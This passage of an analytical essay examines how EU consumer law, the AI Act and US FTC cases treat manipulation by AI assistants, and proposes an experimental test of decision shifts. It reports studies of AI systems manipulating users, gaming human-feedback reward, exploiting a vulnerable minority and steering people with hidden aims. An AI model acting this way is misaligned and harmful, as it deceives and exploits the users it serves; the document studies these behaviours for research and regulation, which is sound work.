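A regional court dismissed the bank's challenge, and the bank appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In 2022 the Council of State asked the CJEU whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of older economic theory. It suggested that the concept should reflect "bounded rationality", the finding that people have a limited capacity to absorb complex information, often decide without all of it, and choose differently when the same options are presented in another way (the framing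 effect).

### What the Advocate General proposed

Emiliou replied that the average consumer need not be perfectly rational. She may gather the relevant information and use it well in some situations, but a court may treat her as unable to do so in others, such as when people tend to buy a product compulsively or under emotional stress. He pointed out that "reasonably" does not mean "perfectly", and that the EU would hardly have adopted the directive if it had thought consumers always act rationally. He read the description as excluding only people so careless or naive that protecting them would be disproportionate, which he called "quite a low minimum threshold".

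The directive protects a person's *ability* to make an informed decision, and he did not think this implied that she would have made one if the trader had behaved properly. An authority therefore need not show that a typical traveller, after a plain offer, would have compared three policies and checked her bank card. She might have refused because she was tired and wanted to finish booking. If the assistant impaired her ability to decide on an informed basis and she bought for that reason, that refusal is still the baseline against which to compare her purchase.

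Emiliou also thought that a trader could exert undue influence through the way it frames an offer. He considered it relevant that loan applicants usually need the money, the contracts are complex, the two offers arrive together, and there is little time to accept them. He suggested that exploiting a customer's misfortune could include mentioning personal events, such as health problems, that would make a loan harder to repay. On that view, frightening stories about hospital bills could count towards aggression even though they contain no threat. This reads "misfortune" broadly, since the event has not happened to the customer and probably never will.

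### What the court decided

The judges avoided the terms *homo economicus* and "bounded rationality" and returned to the familiar description. According to *Who is the average consumer?*, they took "reasonably well-informed" to cover what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not information specific to the transaction. On this approach, the average traveller is presumed to know that medical treatment abroad can be expensive, but not what a particular insurance policy excludes.

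They also held that a "reasonably observant and circumspect" person can have cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). But a risk of bias is not enough unless it is also "duly established" that, in the particular situation, the practice would affect such a person's consent so much that it materially distorts her behaviour.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Poznański thinks it allows courts to construct the average consumer differently, by considering the biases that influence decisions (*The bounded rationality of the average consumer*). Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold, and expect courts in different countries to disagree about when someone has "duly established" a distortion. The practical gain for regulators is modest. A trader can no longer argue that biases are irrelevant because a reasonable consumer has none,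 but a regulator cannot prove anything about the trader's customers just by citing a textbook on framing.

In the bank's case, useful evidence might include a survey of how many borrowers believed the insurance was compulsory, or a comparison of sales with and without a gap between the signatures. The authority must produce this evidence, as Emiliou had stressed when the bank complained that it was having to prove its own innocence. This is awkward in cases about assistants, because the company usually holds the records and can run the tests.

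The CJEU was stricter with the authority than Emiliou had been on whether the practice was aggressive. It held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not on the banned list and does not in itself involve acts of pressure, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Such an offer could still be misleading if it leads people to think they cannot have the loan without the insurance. The CJEU left the Italian court to decide the facts.

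The CJEU also ruled that authorities may not impose the seven-day gap on traders in general as a precaution. Once they have found a particular trader's practice unfair, they may require that trader to allow a reasonable cooling-off period, but only if no equally effective measure would interfere less with its business.

That condition makes the bank's rejected offer important again, because a phone call a week later interferes less than a compulsory gap. Imagine that 50 borrowers in 100 buy the insurance when they sign both contracts together, and 45 of them confirm on the phone that they want to keep it. With a week between the contracts, only 20 come back to buy. The call would have protected very few of the people whose decisions the joint signing had changed. (Some borrowers would also fail to come back because they forgot, so the gap overstates the difference somewhat.)

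According to the official summary in the newsletter of the Italian administrative courts' website (Giustizia amministrativa, 2025), the Council of State ruled on 8 July 2025 that the joint offer is not aggressive in itself without proof that it involved undue influence or could considerably restrict the consumer's freedom of choice. The offer can be aggressive if the trader both gave the consumer no time to reflect and used harassment, coercion or undue influence.

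As in *Orange Polska*, an authority could not rely on the traveller's merged payment step alone. It would have to prove that something else put pressure on the traveller, or show that people thought the insurance came with the flight.

### People who are easier to influence

Some people need more protection than the average consumer, and the UCPD allows for this in two ways. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, a court considers the average member of that group. Article 5(3) covers practices that reach everyone but are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The court again considers the group's average member, provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect.

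| Who the practice affects | Whose reaction a court considers |
|---|---|
| The general public | The average consumer |
| A group at which the trader aims it, such as teenagers | The average member of that group |
| Only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, in a way the trader could foresee | The average member of that group |
| One person, because the trader has tailored it to her | The directive has no separate rule |

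Compass Banca argued that, since the directive has a special rule to protect vulnerable people, everyone else must be capable of acting rationally. Emiliou disagreed, because giving some people extra protection does not imply that the others are invulnerable.

Including credulity is a little odd, since the standard description is partly meant to exclude very credulous people. In practice, a credulous person gets no protection when she is just one careless customer among many, but may get it when she belongs to a group whose credulity the trader could foresee. For example, a company selling miracle cures to the seriously ill could hardly claim that it didn't foresee their credulity.

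The list fits AI assistants less well. A user who has just lost her job, or who has spent a month talking to a chatbot at three in the morning, is not infirm, especially young or unusually credulous. The Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance treats the list as open and accepts that vulnerability can depend on the situation. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would reword the rule. How well the rule protects users of assistants depends largely on whether the final wording covers such temporary states and whether it still requires a group that is clearly identifiable in advance.

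### Whether to define her again

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wants a new definition of the average consumer, but DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, defends the current one as settled law.

Much of the argument for change comes from *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a study for BEUC (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021). It argues that anybody can be vulnerable in digital markets, because a company that observes people continuously can find out when and how each of them is easiest to influence. If that is right, separating ordinary consumers from a few vulnerable groups makes little sense. Hinrichs and De Hert note that in *Compass Banca* the CJEU took up neither this idea nor the Italian court's suggestion that the growing risk of cognitive influence calls for greater protection.

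There is a reasonable case for keeping the current concept of the average consumer. Courts have spent more than 25 years working out what this consumer notices and misunderstands, and a new definition would reopen many of those questions in 27 countries. Judges now also accept that the average consumer can have biases, so part of what reformers wanted is already law. If the law assumed that everyone is always vulnerable, it would be hard to say which attempts at persuasion are acceptable, and some are useful. For example, a traveller who needs insurance may benefit from an assistant that is allowed to mention hospital bills.

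A new definition of the average consumer would help if it told judges to consider how people actually react to a design, but it would not by itself provide evidence of those reactions. An authority that cannot obtain a company's test results would still struggle to prove distortion, so access to those results probably matters more than the definition.

### A norm and a sample

AI developers also have an imaginary person, the average rater whose choices a preference model predicts. With both the average rater and the average consumer, a decision about one person can rest on a judgement about people in general, but the two arise in very different ways.

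The average rater is drawn from a sample, so the preferences change if a developer hires different people or changes the instructions, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they compared collections of ratings. If most raters enjoy flattery, nothing in the procedure identifies this as a mistake. A judge who applies the norm of the average consumer, however, can decide that a practice is misleading even though most customers liked it, as the buyers of a pleasant raspberry-flavoured tea may well have done.

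A judge applying a norm can assume that people are more careful than they are, whereas a sample records the choices of real people, which may surprise whoever collected it. Developers might do well to combine the two by measuring what a representative group of users does and then deciding separately how much care an assistant may expect of them. An approval rate doesn't show what such a group does or how much care to expect.

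The judge also imagines the average consumer facing the decision in question, whereas a rater has no purchase to make. Even if the raters were perfectly representative, their ratings would therefore measure what people like to read and give a developer only indirect evidence of what would change their minds.

### Influence fitted to one person

Both figures work best when everybody sees the same thing, as shoppers did with the egg label. But an assistant can choose its words to suit a single user. It may know from earlier conversations that one traveller's father died after a fall and that another worries constantly about money.

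Suppose an assistant has 50 stories and tells each traveller the one most likely to work on them. Choosing stories at random would change about 2 decisions in 100, but matching them to the person changes 40. A judge who considers any single story could fairly conclude that it would not sway the average consumer. An experiment that tried each story on a random group would find almost no effect, and raters reading the story about the fall would wonder why it would persuade anyone. These numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them.

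One solution is to treat the matching itself as the commercial practice. The UCPD's definition of that term includes a "course of conduct", which could cover a system that selects stories to suit each customer. The judge would then consider how the average traveller reacts to a story the assistant has chosen for her. Most people are susceptible to something, so the average consumer may be quite easy to influence. An experiment that compared travellers who get a matched story with travellers who get a plain offer would detect all 40 changed decisions.

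This works only if the system influences most of the people it deals with. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2% of its users treated the others well, so the average user would have had little to complain about. Article 5(3) might protect the 2%, but a company could object that they were not a "clearly identifiable" group. The model had learned to single them out, and nobody at a company would have needed to know that the group existed. A court would have to decide whether a group counts as identifiable when only the software has identified it, and whether the company should have foreseen that the software might do so.

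According to the Commission's 2021 guidance, a court could even judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it was tailored to. The court would then have to guess how the traveller herself would have decided, which the average consumer test was meant to avoid. A company whose assistant chose a story because of what it knew about her would struggle to argue that it could not have predicted her response. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to hold a trader responsible for one customer's unusual reaction.

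Her approval would be even less informative than before. An ordinary sales pitch may happen to leave a customer content, but a system trained on her own ratings could choose the story partly because it is likely to leave her content. Better evidence would be what the assistant knew about her when it chose the story, and which stories it told people with other worries.

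## Where the law still asks about harm

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many conversations that consumer law leaves out. Its ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to decisions of any kind, so it could protect a user if an assistant manipulates her into ending a friendship or changing her vote. But unlike the UCPD, the ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

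The rest of the wording borrows heavily from the UCPD. The AI system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An authority has to establish each of these elements as well as the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each element, though only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation.

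### Technique and decision

The traveller's stories were hardly subliminal, since they worked because she noticed them. They were also true, so an authority could call them deceptive only by showing that they misled her overall. The term "purposefully manipulative" fits better. The European Commission applies it to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases or situation.

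The Commission says that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no person intended the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because reinforcement learning from human feedback "can be 'gamed' through manipulative techniques". Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded this kind of behaviour. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A company that trained its assistant on approval and never looked for manipulation would have trouble relying on this exemption.

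The ban also covers influence that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so it could in principle protect Klenk's Zaire, who knows why she sees advertisements for baby products.

The European Commission interprets the next element surprisingly strictly. To make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". The traveller may have known the price of the policy, but she did not know that people who hear such stories buy more often. If courts accept this reading, a company could impair a decision by hiding how its assistant persuades people, even if it disclosed everything about the product.

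The Act refers to techniques "causing" people to take a different decision, whereas the UCPD also covers practices that are merely likely to do so. The Commission considers a likely effect sufficient under both. A company facing a large fine would probably contest that generous reading of the Act. The distinction does not affect the traveller's case, because the traveller is assumed to have declined if the offer had been plain.

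### How much harm is significant

The insurance case probably does not meet the law's harm requirement, even if an authority can prove everything else. The traveller paid an ordinary price for cover that many careful people buy. If her bank card already covered her, she wasted perhaps 40 euros.

Suppose a million travellers hear the stories, and the stories change 30 decisions in every 100, as in the earlier invented example. Then 300,000 people spend a total of €12 million that they would otherwise have kept. The European Commission's factors for judging whether harm is significant include its severity, its duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. But the Commission adds that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. On that view, taking €12 million in small amounts from many people would not be significant harm, although taking one pensioner's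 savings might be.

In one example from the guidelines, an AI system targets older people whose cognitive abilities have declined and sells them unnecessary insurance, which leads to lost savings, debt and distress. A neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require separate proof that the system impaired an informed decision, but it too requires significant harm.

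None of this makes the user's approval decisive. If a real assistant encouraged transplant patients to skip their medicine, as the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation did, the patients' gratitude would be no defence, and an authority could act before anyone lost an organ. The harm element concerns a decision's likely effects on people, so the ban is close to Barnhill's definition of manipulation as influence that typically goes against a person's self-interest. An authority would therefore consider whether such policies are usually worth buying, regardless of how one traveller's holiday turned out.

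Manipulation can fall outside the ban because its result is good. The clearest example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The European Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. That seems right for people who asked for this treatment, but the example does not depend on their having asked. The Commission does rely on user choice in a separate example, where it considers a system that teaches a language by subliminal methods not manipulative at all because the system is open and users choose it freely. Someone who enjoys smoking and came to the chatbot for help with stress has made no such choice, and the ban would still not protect him.

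The Commission lists the smoking chatbot under manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It therefore accepts that a system can manipulate people without harming them. Harm limits what the Act prohibits but isn't part of the definition of a manipulative technique. Sunstein similarly separates what manipulation is from whether it might be justified.

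### A ban that depends on consent

Article 5 now also contains a prohibition that does not require harm. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without her consent. The text, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and to cover the making of that particular image. Someone who later finds such an image flattering has not consented to its creation, so her approval would not help the company.

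Lawmakers could leave harm out here because the forbidden act is easy to identify and a company can ask permission beforehand. Influence is harder to regulate this way because an assistant affects its users with almost everything it writes, and nobody could consent to each sentence in advance. Users can still consent to a method, as the language learner does, or as the traveller would if she asked the assistant to frighten her into buying insurance.

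### Manipulation through an interface

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are often called dark patterns. The European Commission treats them as examples of the techniques covered by the AI Act's ban when they are likely to cause significant harm, but Article 25 has no such condition. The Digital Services Act's preamble mentions that dark patterns can lead people into decisions with negative consequences, though a platform can break the rule without causing any.

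Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act has similar wording. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would forbid interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. Article 10 does not mention harm, which looks deliberate because Article 13 bans certain personalised prices only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm.

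| Rule | Whom it binds | Must harm be likely? | Could it cover the insurance sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | No | Probably not, because it excludes practices that the UCPD covers |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 16e | Companies that sell financial services, including insurance, at a distance | No | Yes, at least for the payment step |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Any trader with an online interface | No | Yes, at least for the payment step |

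Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, which store information for their users and make it available to the public, as a hotel marketplace or a social network does. A private conversation with an assistant is not normally such a service. Even if the traveller's assistant belonged to a marketplace, Article 25 would probably not apply, because it excludes practices covered by the UCPD and selling insurance is a commercial practice.

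Article 16e, which has applied since June 2026, fills part of this gap with a similar ban that covers how financial services are sold online. The proposed Article 10 would incorporate this ban and extend it to other products.

It is less clear whether an assistant's words are part of an "interface". The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chat window is one. The merged payment step is also plainly part of the interface's design. The stories are harder to classify. The practices that Article 25 singles out are giving some choices more prominence, asking repeatedly for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A company could argue that these practices concern how choices are arranged, and that applying the rule to every sentence on a screen would extend a law about design to everything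 traders write.

The argument for including the words seems stronger, at least when an assistant makes the sale. In a chat, the replies are most of what the user sees and the main way she reaches a choice. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the proposal would ban ten design practices, including repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. If a pop-up that keeps asking "Are you sure?" breaks that rule, it would be odd if an assistant could keep asking the same thing in conversation. A frightening story told once is a very different case, though, and a court might well treat it as ordinary sales talk governed by the UCPD.

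### Stopping a practice and compensating for it

Harm also matters when consumers seek individual remedies. An authority can prohibit a practice under the UCPD without proving loss, but since 2022 Article 11a of the directive has required member states to provide remedies to consumers "harmed by" unfair practices. These include compensation for damage and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Member states set the conditions for these remedies and may take account of the damage suffered.

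A traveller who paid twice for the same cover could claim the wasted premium if her national law's other conditions were met, but one who paid a fair price for useful cover would usually have no loss to claim for. The second traveller might argue that losing a free choice is itself a harm and ask to cancel the policy. That argument could succeed under the directive, but it might not, and since she is happy with the policy, she is unlikely to make it.

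The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 draws the same distinction for groups of consumers. A qualified consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or asking the affected consumers whether they want to take part. If it seeks compensation for them, their wishes matter, and national law determines whether they must opt in or may opt out. This makes sense because a satisfied traveller can turn down a refund only for herself.

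### Postcards from satisfied customers

The Seventh Circuit dealt with satisfied travellers in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amy Travel Service, Inc* (1989). The case concerned companies that sold "vacation passports" by telephone for about $300. Callers using one script began by telling people that this was not a sales call. The passport entitled two people to flights and a week's lodging for no more than one "full-economy" fare, which buyers naturally assumed was cheap.

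A full-economy ticket was the most expensive coach fare available. In one example, that fare from Washington to Honolulu was $1,936, while another agent charged $1,198 for the entire holiday for two.

About 25,000 people did travel, and some of them sent the company postcards and letters from their holidays. The company offered these as evidence that it had not deceived its customers. The trial court excluded them and the Seventh Circuit agreed, holding that "the existence of some satisfied customers does not constitute a defense". The case was about what the company had told people when it sold the passports, and whether customers later enjoyed their trips was not evidence of that.

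The satisfied customers did affect how much the defendants had to pay. The trial court ordered them to pay about $6.6 million, an amount that excluded customers who had taken their trips. Taking a trip is a rough measure of satisfaction and an even rougher measure of loss, because someone who enjoyed Honolulu could still have paid $1,000 too much. The Supreme Court has since held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), that the provision the trial court used does not allow courts to order repayment, but that ruling did not affect the point about satisfied customers.

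In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit was more generous to buyers. Figgie had misled people about how well its heat detectors would protect them in a house fire, and argued that the detectors still had some value. The court replied that someone who buys rhinestones sold as diamonds should be able to get all her money back, because the misrepresentation tainted her decision to buy. Buyers who learned the truth and still wanted their detectors could keep them. *Figgie* is mainly about refunds, but it supports the same principle as *Amy Travel*, that a product's usefulness does not excuse deception in selling it.

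These rulings help the traveller only if the assistant deceived her. Under American law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a choice changed by deception as an injury in itself. If the true stories did not mislead her, the FTC would have to use its separate test for unfair practices. That test requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

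The FTC can count a small loss to many people as substantial, so the €12 million in the earlier example might matter more under the FTC's standard than under the AI Act. But the company would reply that the travellers received useful insurance and could have declined it. The company would probably win unless the payment step had hidden the insurance.

### Whether harm should be a condition

The case for a harm threshold is strongest where the penalties are severe. A company that breaks the AI Act's ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly. Developers need some idea in advance of what will attract a fine that large, but nobody has drawn an exact line between vivid persuasion and manipulation, as the argument over Sunstein's word "sufficiently" showed. With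 a harm condition, a company that misjudges the line in a trivial case does not face the Act's heaviest penalty.

Authorities also have limited resources, and if they had to investigate every manipulative sentence, they would have little time for the dangerous ones. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU added 38 people to its AI Office in July 2026 to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Their work covers cyberattacks and loss of control as well as harmful manipulation by the most capable models, while national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) shows that the rules were first tested on lab incidents, not insurance stories.

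An authority can put serious cases first without making the others lawful. The UCPD already works this way. As the UPC case showed, a small loss can reduce the penalty but does not excuse the trader. The law also doesn't need the harm element to protect ordinary persuasion. The European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by whether the influence is open, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them judge for themselves, so an honest charity appeal passes the test however much money it raises.

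A harm threshold also offers only limited certainty. Authorities must weigh a list of factors case by case to decide whether harm is significant, and the Commission admits that psychological harm is particularly hard to measure. A company accused of causing it would present its satisfaction scores, as Amy Travel presented its postcards. Approval would then serve as evidence that nobody suffered, even though the Act gives it no formal role. As Domínguez de Olazábal argues about addictive design, we can learn very little from people's enjoyment of a service about whether they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them there.

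A more basic objection is that a harm threshold protects people's interests but not their choices. Fassiaux (2023), in *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, defines consumer autonomy as the ability to make decisions without undue commercial influence, and argues that marketing with AI is legitimate only if it respects that ability. A person whose assistant makes many small decisions for her could lose much of that autonomy without ever suffering significant harm.

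A reasonable compromise is to require significant harm for imposing the heaviest fines or taking a system off the market, but not for finding that the system manipulated someone. EU law comes fairly close to this for purchases, because the UCPD covers the less harmful cases, but not for other decisions. If a system manipulates a user into ending a friendship, for example, the AI Act's ban applies only if losing the friend is likely to do the user significant harm.

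## What an outcome-independent test for AI assistants would contain

A developer who wants to know whether an assistant manipulates people needs one test for all kinds of decisions, from buying insurance to ending a friendship. No law or industry standard contains such a test. The one proposed here takes most of its structure from the UCPD and also draws on recent experiments, which measure things that judges have to estimate.

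| Part of the test | What the law supplies | What a tester has to add |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable decision | The "transactional decision", which includes deciding to do nothing | Decisions that have nothing to do with buying |
| A baseline | What the person would "otherwise" have decided, if the trader had behaved properly | A real comparison group |
| A reference person or group | The average consumer, or the average member of a vulnerable group | Measurements of actual users, including small groups that the assistant treats differently |
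| Impaired deliberation | Impairment of the "ability to make an informed decision" | Evidence of how the influence worked |
| A threshold of size | An "appreciable" impairment and a "likely" change of decision | A number, with a margin for chance |
| No term for benefit or approval | The UCPD's rule that an authority need not prove loss | The same rule for decisions outside commerce |

### Finding a decision to count

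Insurance is an easy case because the traveller either buys it or doesn't. A conversation about a friendship or an illness may not include such a clear choice, so the tester has to look for an action they can count, such as sending a message or cancelling an appointment.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with an app and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative tactics into six kinds. Some replies implied that the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving, and others ignored the goodbye. Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said what she wants to do. A randomised test like the one suggested for the bedtime secret could measure how many real users keep talking because of such replies.

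### Measuring the shift

The size of an influence is the difference between two probabilities:

decision shift = P(choice | influence) − P(choice | baseline)

P(choice | influence) is the probability that a random member of the reference group makes the choice after the influence. P(choice | baseline) is the same probability in the comparison case. A tester can estimate both by randomly assigning people to two versions of the assistant. If 50 of 100 travellers buy insurance after the vivid stories and 20 of 100 buy it after a neutral offer, the shift is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

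This is a net figure, so the purchase figures are consistent with anywhere from 30 to 70 changed decisions. The total would be 70 if the stories put off all 20 people who would have accepted the neutral offer and persuaded 50 others.

The groups must also be large enough to distinguish a real shift from chance. With only 100 people in each group, a measured shift of 30 points is compatible with a true shift of roughly 17 to 43 points. To have a good chance of detecting a shift from 20% to 25%, the test would need about 1,100 people per group. Large companies can easily find that many users, but outside researchers often struggle to.

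The threshold applies to the share of decisions that changed, not to the money at stake. An assistant that changes 30 in 100 decisions about a five-euro seat reservation exceeds it by as much as one that changes 30 in 100 decisions about mortgages. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and judges make a similar choice less openly when they decide what is "appreciable".

### Four ways to sell the same policy

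Honest argument also changes decisions, so a change in decision alone doesn't show manipulation. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 travellers to each of four versions of its assistant.

| Version | What the assistant does | Buyers | Decision shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral offer | States the price and cover, and asks | 20 | (baseline) |
| Plain statistics | Also says how often travellers suffer large losses | 25 | 5 points |
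| Vivid stories | Tells the frightening stories and includes the insurance in the payment step | 50 | 30 points |
| Stories with safeguards | Tells the same stories, then gives the statistics, clearly separates the insurance from the flight and pauses before asking | 27 | 7 points |

The plain statistics persuade about five more people. These people learned something relevant and acted on it, which is how we want an assistant's information to influence users. A higher threshold would not separate good influence from bad, because a true warning that the airline was about to go bankrupt might shift 60 decisions in 100, twice as many as the stories.

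The drop from 50 to 27 is more informative. Both groups heard the same stories. If the stories had given people a good reason to buy, most of the extra buyers should still have had that reason after reading the statistics and taking a moment to think. But the safeguards removed 23 of the 30 points. Most of the stories' effect therefore seems to have depended on travellers not knowing the odds, not seeing the insurance as a separate purchase, or not having time to consider it, which is good evidence that their deliberation was impaired.

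The drop does not show which safeguard mattered. If separating the two purchases alone would have lowered the number to 27, the payment page was the problem and the stories may have been fairly harmless. To find out, the company would have to test every combination of the three safeguards, including none, which takes eight versions of the sales pitch.

The safeguards may also have reduced sales simply because people got distracted during the pause and closed the app. The company can check this by adding the same safeguards to the neutral offer. If about 25 people then buy, the stories add almost nothing once travellers can think properly. If only 10 buy, the safeguards discourage purchases in general, and the stories still add 17 points. In that case, the company would miss a large influence if it took the figure of 27 as reassuring.

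Nothing in these results shows how many travellers ought to buy insurance, and the tester doesn't need to know.

### When a pause changes nothing

If 48 people had still bought after the safeguards, the result would have been harder to interpret. The stories might have given them a reason they still accepted after reflection, or they might just have still been afraid after the pause.

Influence can outlast a pause. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and other scenarios with a chatbot without that instruction. The first chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The second produced no change. Participants did not notice the persuasive intent and rated the two chatbots equally likable and convincing,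 so no one could have told from the ratings which one had changed their minds.

Making people stop and reflect may not help much either. *AI Watchdog* tested a browser tool on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant that steered them. Without the tool, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. When the tool warned them at the moment of steering, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either other figure. In their e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told readers in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". The share of readers who chose a promoted book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

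A large drop after safeguards is evidence that the influence impaired deliberation, but the absence of a drop isn't evidence that the influence was fair.

### Inferring how the influence worked

Nobody observes deliberation directly, so any judgment that an assistant impaired it is an inference. The concept is also hard to define. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that much sensible thinking bypasses conscious deliberation. We usually accept what a credible person tells us without examining it, and mental shortcuts often serve us well. If every such influence impaired deliberation, an assistant would be manipulating someone by telling her the correct train time.

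A tester should therefore check something narrower, whether people lacked or misjudged a fact they needed to decide. One way is to ask them questions with known answers. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 faces a large hospital bill. If people who got the neutral offer put the figure at about one in 800, and those who heard the stories put it at one in 20, the stories made people overestimate the risk. But if people who got the neutral offer guess one in 50,000 and the stories bring the guess close to one in 1,000, the stories corrected a mistake, which would support the defence that the traveller had been ignoring a real danger. Because such questions may themselves make people think, the company should ask them only in separate groups and leave those groups out of the purchase figures.

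Transcripts provide weaker evidence of a tactic's effect than experiments that randomly add or remove it. Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots were most successful when they added caveats about the books they were not promoting. But the chatbots adapted their tactics to each reader, so they may have added more caveats for readers who were already wavering, which could explain their success.

This answers only part of the objection. Experiments can show that a feature changed people's decisions and caused them to misunderstand something. Someone still has to judge whether the misunderstanding is bad enough to count as impaired deliberation, much as a court judges whether packaging misleads. The evidence makes that judgement easier to check.

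### What experiments on manipulative assistants have measured

Several research groups have run parts of this test. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants. One served the user's interests, one had a hidden aim, and one had both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants faced hypothetical problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking with the assistant.

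| Cases in which people moved to a harmful option | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim produced a shift of about 33 points for money and 30 for emotions, though the figures in the paper's abstract would make the money shift about 27 points. Adding the psychological tactics made no clear difference to these rates.

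Without the comparison group, all of the 61.4% would have been blamed on the assistant with the hidden aim, although many people also moved to a harmful option after talking to the neutral one. However, the neutral assistant also moved people to the best option in 31.7% of the money cases, compared with 5.3% for the assistant with the hidden aim. Part of the gap between the two assistants therefore reflects how much good advice helped.

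Most participants found the assistants that steered them helpful. In the emotional problems, 86.4% found the assistant with the hidden aim helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral one. In the financial problems, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%, so ratings did reflect some of the difference between the assistants.

Sabour and colleagues decided in advance which options were harmful. That suits a study of harm, but their measure of harmful shifts would miss an assistant that manipulated people into choosing the best option. An outcome-independent test also has to count shifts toward the best option when manipulation caused them.

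### The DeepMind study

In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side and counted changes toward that side, whether or not it was the better option for the participant. The 10,101 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and each took part in one of three domains. In public policy, they considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements.

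About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the same goal but was instead instructed not to deceive. The rest turned over information cards, which also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and the shifts might have been larger against a neutral baseline.

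The following shares, calculated from the study's counts, cover people who initially opposed the side the model or cards favoured.

| Changed sides | One-sided cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Conversation had a large effect in finance, a smaller one in public policy and a mixed one in health. In health, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. A developer who tested an assistant only on supplements would have badly underestimated its influence on investments.

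The researchers call the frequency of manipulative tactics "propensity" and the change in people's beliefs or behaviour "efficacy". They measured propensity only in the policy conversations, using another language model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the share of replies with a tactic more than tripled, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be chance. In the health conversations, the same instruction clearly affected how many people changed sides.

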